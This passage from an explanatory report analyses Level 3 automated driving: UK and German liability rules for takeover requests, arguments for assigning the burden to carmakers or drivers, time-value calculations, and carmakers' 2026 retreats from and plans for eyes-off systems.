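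German lawmakers had reason to impose the duty, since a car may fail to detect that it has left its operating conditions. If courts interpret "obvious" narrowly, the duty covers events much like SAE International's example of a car pulling hard to one side. If they interpret it broadly, a careful driver would have to keep looking up, which would make the permission to turn away much less useful.

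### Who is liable when a takeover fails?

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway gives its user ten seconds to take over. The table compares how the UK and German Acts would treat the user at different moments. The British column covers criminal liability for how the car is driven, and the German column covers the duty to take over. Neither Act fixes the period at ten seconds.

| What happens | UK user-in-charge | German driver |
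| --- | --- | --- |
| The car crashes without having made a request | Immune | In breach only if she recognised the problem or it was obvious |
| The car crashes six seconds after the request, while she is still putting her laptop away | Immune | In breach only if she delayed without good reason |
| The car crashes after twelve seconds, and she has ignored the request | No longer immune | In breach |
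| She takes over and hits a car in the next lane | Judged as a driver | Judged as a driver |

Six seconds after a request to take back control, the British rule is easier to apply than the German one, because a court needs to know only when the request began and how long the driver had to respond. In Germany, "without delay" means without culpable delay, so a court has to decide how quickly the driver could reasonably have responded. It might accept that she needed a few seconds to look around, but it probably would not accept that she finished an email first.

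The rule in the last row is hard on drivers because, as the road study by Pipkorn and colleagues suggests, a driver who promptly obeys the request may become liable before she has understood the traffic. She keeps the British immunity for longer if she waits until the eighth second. This gives her a reason to wait, which may also be safer if the car can handle the road in the meantime.

A driver who misunderstands a request to take back control is usually as liable as one who ignores it. In a car approved under Regulation No. 157, the Gothenburg drivers who mistook a request for a warning about their hands could have become liable as drivers without realising it. Both British and German law generally judge carelessness by what a careful driver would have done, so an honest mistake isn't a defence in itself. The mistake may still matter if the display would have misled a careful driver too,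 since that would be a reason to blame the carmaker.

Compensation for victims follows different rules. Under the UK's 2018 Act, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the carmaker. But the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car start driving itself when this was not appropriate. So an injured driver could lose her claim by misjudging when to use the system. In Germany, the car's registered keeper is liable to victims even without fault, and the driver is liable unless she proves she was not at fault.

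In August 2026, China was considering a draft traffic law that would shift liability for crashes and traffic violations to the carmaker while Level 3 functions are active, according to *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026).

A rule of that kind depends largely on how "active" is defined. When a driver sleeps through a takeover request, the system keeps steering and then carries out its minimum risk manoeuvre. If the system counts as active until the car has stopped, the carmaker would be responsible even though the driver ignored every alarm. If it stops being active when the request begins, the driver would be responsible for a car she isn't controlling and may not have had time to check. The British approach lies between these. The driver keeps her immunity for the whole transition period, then loses it whether or not she has taken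 the wheel.

Whichever rule applies, a court needs to know what the car did. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants crash reports to state whether the system was outside its operating conditions, whether it failed, and whether it issued a request to intervene or began to bring the car to a safe stop. A court could use these records to establish whether the driver received a warning, but not whether she understood it.

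### The case for putting the burden on carmakers

Consumer Reports argues that an engaged system takes the role of the driver, so regulators should judge it as a driver. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the person reading in the front seat knew that the system has trouble with faded lane markings, because the carmaker chose the sensors, ran the tests and decided where the system may operate. The carmaker can also correct a weakness in every car with one update, whereas teaching drivers about it would have to succeed with every owner.

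Liability also affects whether a carmaker has a financial incentive to improve drivers' understanding. Suppose one takeover request in 1,000 involves a hazard that will cause a €1 million crash unless the driver takes over properly, and 20% of drivers fail to do so. If the carmaker remains liable, each request costs it €200 on average (0.001 × 0.2 × €1,000,000). Halving the failure rate with a clearer display or better instruction would save it €100 per request. If liability passes to the driver as soon as the request begins, the carmaker saves nothing by improving the driver's response. It also has an incentive to issue a request whenever the system is slightly unsure, which would make drivers liable more often and interrupt them unnecessarily.

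The same pressure can discourage a carmaker from finding out what drivers know. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that the documents the new rules require, combined with American litigants' broad rights to demand evidence, would create an unprecedented legal burden. It wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in court. A carmaker that tested its customers and found that a third of them misunderstood the takeover request would have produced such an analysis. Protecting it would make honest testing less risky for the company, but could deprive an injured person of the best evidence that the company knew about the problem.

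Consumer Reports and the Alliance complain that the draft global regulation does not explain how to measure a "competent and careful human driver", the standard an automated system has to meet. They disagree about who should check. Consumer Reports wants meaningful independent assessment, because otherwise a carmaker's safety case could become mere paperwork. The Alliance prefers the American practice of letting carmakers certify their own vehicles, and wants any independent reviewers to be allowed to work for the carmaker they review. If carmakers are responsible for drivers' understanding, self-certification is a weak safeguard, because the company would design the test and also grade it.

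### The case for putting it on drivers

Some failures come from choices that only the driver can make. In Wörle and Metz's simulator study, most of the people who said they might sleep at Level 3 already knew that it was forbidden. A fine might deter them, whereas making the carmaker pay for a resulting crash would spare them one consequence of sleeping, though they would still risk injury.

Carmakers also cannot easily reach second owners or people who borrow a car. Requiring the person who hands over the keys to explain the system would cost little but be hard to enforce. Requiring the car to verify each driver's understanding would mean identifying drivers and storing their results. The Alliance already objects that continuous monitoring may conflict with biometric privacy laws in states such as Illinois and Texas. It also asks for clearer definitions of "awake" and "correctly seated".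 If regulators have trouble defining those terms, they would find "understands the limits" even harder to define.

A driver's duty works only for things she can reasonably know, because punishment can't deter a mistake she has no reason to think she is making. She knows whether she has slept or been drinking and that ignoring an alarm is dangerous, and she can learn in a minute that a takeover request means she must do all the driving. It is much less reasonable to hold her responsible for not knowing that a radar filters out stationary lorries, particularly if the dealer never mentioned it and the law did not require anyone to check that she knew.

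## What is automated driving worth if the driver must stay ready?

Automated driving can offer safety, comfort and time for other things. How much of each the driver gets depends on what she still has to do.

| Benefit | She must supervise (Level 2) | She must only respond (Level 3) | No fallback user (Level 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Depends on the car and on her attention | Depends mainly on the car until she takes over | Depends on the car |
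| Comfort | Less steering and pedal work | Also no need to watch the road | The same as Level 3, without the need to stay ready |
| Time | Podcasts and conversation, as in any car | Reading, email and films, with interruptions | Almost anything, including sleep |

Drivers who must supervise the car therefore keep much of the comfort of automated driving but gain almost no time for other things. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) promoted the freedom to switch to other activities at up to 60 km/h when the company launched its Level 3 system.

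The effect on safety is harder to judge, because a watching driver catches some of the car's errors and handing control back to the driver adds risks. BMW Group also claimed that Level 3 improves safety, but a carmaker's launch announcement is weak evidence.

### A trip of 60 minutes

Suppose 30 minutes of a 60-minute trip fall within the operating conditions. The car issues four takeover requests, and the driver loses two minutes of useful activity to each. That leaves her 22 minutes (30 − 4 × 2), just over a third of the trip.

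The two minutes are an assumption. Liang and colleagues found that drivers usually take the controls within seconds. She spends the rest of the two minutes driving until the car can take over again and then finding her place in the book. Four requests in half an hour is close to the rate in the Dutch experiment, where driving examiners received one about every seven minutes.

If automation covers C minutes and the driver loses m minutes to each of n requests, the useful time is C − nm minutes, or zero if that is negative. In the table, m is always two minutes.

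| Minutes within the operating conditions | 1 request | 4 requests | 8 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 28 | 22 | 14 |
| 50 | 48 | 42 | 34 |

Coverage affects the total more than the number of requests does. Starting from 22 minutes, a 10% increase in coverage adds three minutes, while a 10% cut in requests adds less than one. Eliminating requests would add only eight. Longer coverage may bring more requests, but the driver still gains time. If requests keep coming every 7.5 minutes, 50 minutes of coverage leaves her about 37.

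Takeover requests matter more if the driver needs to concentrate. Four evenly spaced requests split her 22 free minutes into stretches of five and a half. She can answer a short email in that time, but if she needs ten minutes to make progress on a report, she can't use any of the 22 minutes for it. Two requests would leave her only four more minutes in total, but she would have two stretches of 13 minutes, each long enough to work on the report.

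### How much would a driver pay for that time?

Economists describe the value of travel time as what a traveller would pay to shorten a journey. If automation lets her do something enjoyable or useful on the way, she would pay less to shorten it. The fall in that value measures what the automation is worth to her.

*Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* (2019) applied this idea in a survey of 512 Sydney residents. The survey concerned autonomous cars in general, so its estimates cannot be assumed to apply to a driver who has to answer takeover requests. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that people would get much work done, citing Singleton (2019), who suggests that the ride may be too uncomfortable for much multitasking and that travellers mostly do other things to pass the time. Respondents' fear of an unfamiliar technology may also have affected their answers.

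BMW charged €6,000 for its Level 3 option. A commuter who makes 400 trips a year for five years, with 22 useful minutes of automated driving on each, gets 733 hours of use. The option is worth its price if automation lowers the amount she would pay to avoid an hour in the car by at least €8.18. If it lowers that amount from €12 to €9, the benefit is €3 an hour, or €2,200 in total.

Half an hour of coverage is also a generous assumption for a system that works only in slow traffic. If she spends ten minutes of each trip in a queue and gets one request to take back control, she has eight useful minutes per trip, and the break-even value rises to €22.50 an hour. According to Jacobs, Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year in the United States, on top of the hardware. At eight useful minutes per trip, the subscription alone comes to about $47 an hour.

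### BMW, Mercedes and Stellantis retreat

In 2026, BMW and Mercedes dropped Level 3 from the updated versions of the cars that had offered it. BMW had sold its system, Personal Pilot L3, only since March 2024, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

| System | Driver's duty | Top speed | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Respond | 60 km/h | €6,000 |
| BMW motorway assistant | Supervise | 130 km/h | €1,450 on the iX3, including city functions |
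| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | Respond | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | About €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | Respond | 40 mph (64 km/h) | $2,500 a year plus hardware |

S&P Global gives the German price range for Drive Pilot and reports that conditions and geography still limited the system at 95 km/h.

BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, says that too few customers bought Level 3. In BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), he predicts that some cars will eventually need it but that advanced Level 2 systems will become the norm in the mass market because they offer more for the money. Movemnt's *BMW and Mercedes scrap plans for Level 3 autonomy* quotes a BMW spokesperson who also blamed the costs of the system, validation and regulatory monitoring.

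Mercedes gives a similar account. A spokesman said the company did not want to sell a system that did little for customers, and expected to have a better one within two or three years. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that it may have been "too early". Motor1 also says Mercedes plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. That seems to be wrong, because Auto.cz cites several company statements that it is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, though without a date.

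Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its automated driving system was ready for deployment, according to 蔺, but had shelved it by that August. The reasons were high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand, according to *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), a Reuters report published by TimesLIVE. Because the system never went on sale, its cancellation reflects what the company expected of customers rather than how they behaved.

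### Was the demand on the driver to blame?

Low speeds and few roads are the best-supported explanation. Both German carmakers complain of limited benefit to customers, and the trip calculation shows why a system that works only in traffic queues offers so little. National law limits use further, because each country has to adopt the UN's Level 3 rules before drivers can use such a system, and only a few have done so, according to S&P Global. By contrast, BMW can offer its Level 2 system in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

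Level 3 systems are also expensive, and low sales raise the cost per car. A Level 3 car needs extra sensors and backups for its brakes, steering and power supply, so that a single fault cannot cause a loss of control. In a McKinsey survey cited by Reuters, people in the industry put the cost of developing a motorway Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double that of a Level 2 system that also works in cities. At $1.5 billion, development costs $15,000 per car if spread over 100,000 cars and $1,500 if spread over a million, but a carmaker is unlikely to sell a million cars with an option that works only in traffic jams.

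Liability is harder to separate from the other two. S&P Global attributes the narrow operating conditions partly to the manufacturer's liability while Level 3 is active. If so, a buyer who rejects the system because it works only up to 60 km/h is reacting indirectly to the law.

The evidence that drivers disliked having to stay ready is much weaker. BMW and Mercedes do not give it as a reason in these statements. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that the handover problem was "managed rather than solved", but this is an analyst's opinion, and it is more about the technology than buyers' reasons. S&P Global offers more direct evidence, reporting that regular deactivation disappointed customers. Each deactivation means a handover, but customers may have minded losing the automation more than having to respond.

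Buyers' choices also count against this explanation. Many chose Level 2, which requires constant attention, over Level 3, which only requires the driver to respond when asked to take over. They therefore cannot have been avoiding the duty to stay aware. But the Level 2 system was also cheaper and worked at more than twice the speed, so their choice doesn't show that they placed no value on being able to look away.

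A Level 3 system that worked at 130 km/h in most weather would be a better test. If it cost little more than Level 2 and people still didn't buy it, the duty to respond would become a more likely explanation. Owners' records could also help. If owners regularly switched the system on and then watched the road, they would be getting little of the free time they paid for, whether out of caution or because interruptions made reading pointless.

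### Ford, General Motors and Honda

Ford announced in January 2026 that it would offer eyes-off driving on affordable electric cars from 2028. Its design and technology chief, Doug Field, told Reuters that the company could start saving customers time immediately. Ford also has a commercial motive. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Taking ‘Eyes-Off’ the ADAS Future* reports that Ford expected Level 2 to become so common that customers might stop paying premium subscription fees for it. In 2023, Field said he wanted Level 3 to work everywhere that Ford's hands-free Level 2 BlueCruise system did, which would address the coverage problem.

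Ford's latest announcement, in December 2026, was about another supervised system, the second generation of BlueCruise. It will drive from motorway entry to exit, including interchanges, according to Levin's *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. Levin reports plans to extend it to more types of road but does not mention eyes-off driving, so Ford's January statement is still the source for the 2028 date.

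General Motors plans to start with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV, as early as 2028. The system is to cover 600,000 miles of mapped motorways, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026). In October 2026 the company added its best-selling petrol SUVs and pickups to the plan, with crossovers to follow, Walford reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026). EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026) says there is no schedule for these later models.

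Honda's plans are less certain. It was developing Level 3 for its 0 Series electric cars, but in March 2026 it cancelled two of them, the 0 SUV and 0 Saloon. Both were meant to support eyes-off driving, according to Kamel's *Honda Cancels 0 SUV And 0 Saloon EVs Ahead Of Planned Launch* (2026). The cancellations are poor evidence against Level 3, because Honda blamed them on American tariffs, changes in the electric-car business and weaker competitiveness in Asia, in its statement in Auto Express' *Honda Series 0 is dead on arrival*.

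### Supervised driving or no fallback user

Carmakers can avoid the Level 3 handover by keeping the driver responsible throughout, as hands-free Level 2 systems do. These systems are getting cheaper. Ford will fit the hardware for its new system to every Fathom, an electric pickup due in 2027 from $28,350, and General Motors sells a Chevrolet Bolt with hands-free driving for $35,655, according to Lichtenberg's *The price is really the point* (2026). Fathom buyers will pay extra to activate the system, and Ford's BlueCruise currently costs $495 a year.

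People do use such systems, and Ford says they have driven a billion miles hands-free with BlueCruise since 2021. Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that use rose by 88% in 2025, but Ford also put 80% more equipped vehicles on the road that year than the year before, so the average owner may not have used it much more. New owners also get three months free, so mileage is an uncertain guide to what people would pay.

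On the 60-minute trip, a supervised system might steer for most of the hour, but the driver would have no time to read. The awareness problem would also remain, because she would still be responsible for noticing what the car misses, as drivers were in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

Level 4 automation removes the driver's duty to respond. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that a Level 3 car has to detect that it needs help, warn the driver and then keep driving for at least six seconds, "probably much more". He thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4 in enough conditions to be useful. A car that can drive safely for as long as an unresponsive person needs already meets part of the requirement for Level 4, but it must also be able to bring itself to safety every time nobody responds.

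Such cars are further off for private buyers. Burzer expects Level 4 in a production Mercedes some time after 2030. General Motors hopes its technology will eventually let cars run errands with nobody inside, as Chilton reports in *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* (2026).

Coverage would still limit what Level 4 is worth. If the car handled the same 30 minutes with only one takeover request, planned for the end, the driver would have 28 useful minutes instead of 22. A Level 3 system that covered 45 minutes, with four requests, would give her 37. The 28 minutes would be uninterrupted, though, and she could sleep through them. She would still have to drive the other half of the trip, so she would need to wake up fit to drive, or the car would have to park near the exit until she was ready.
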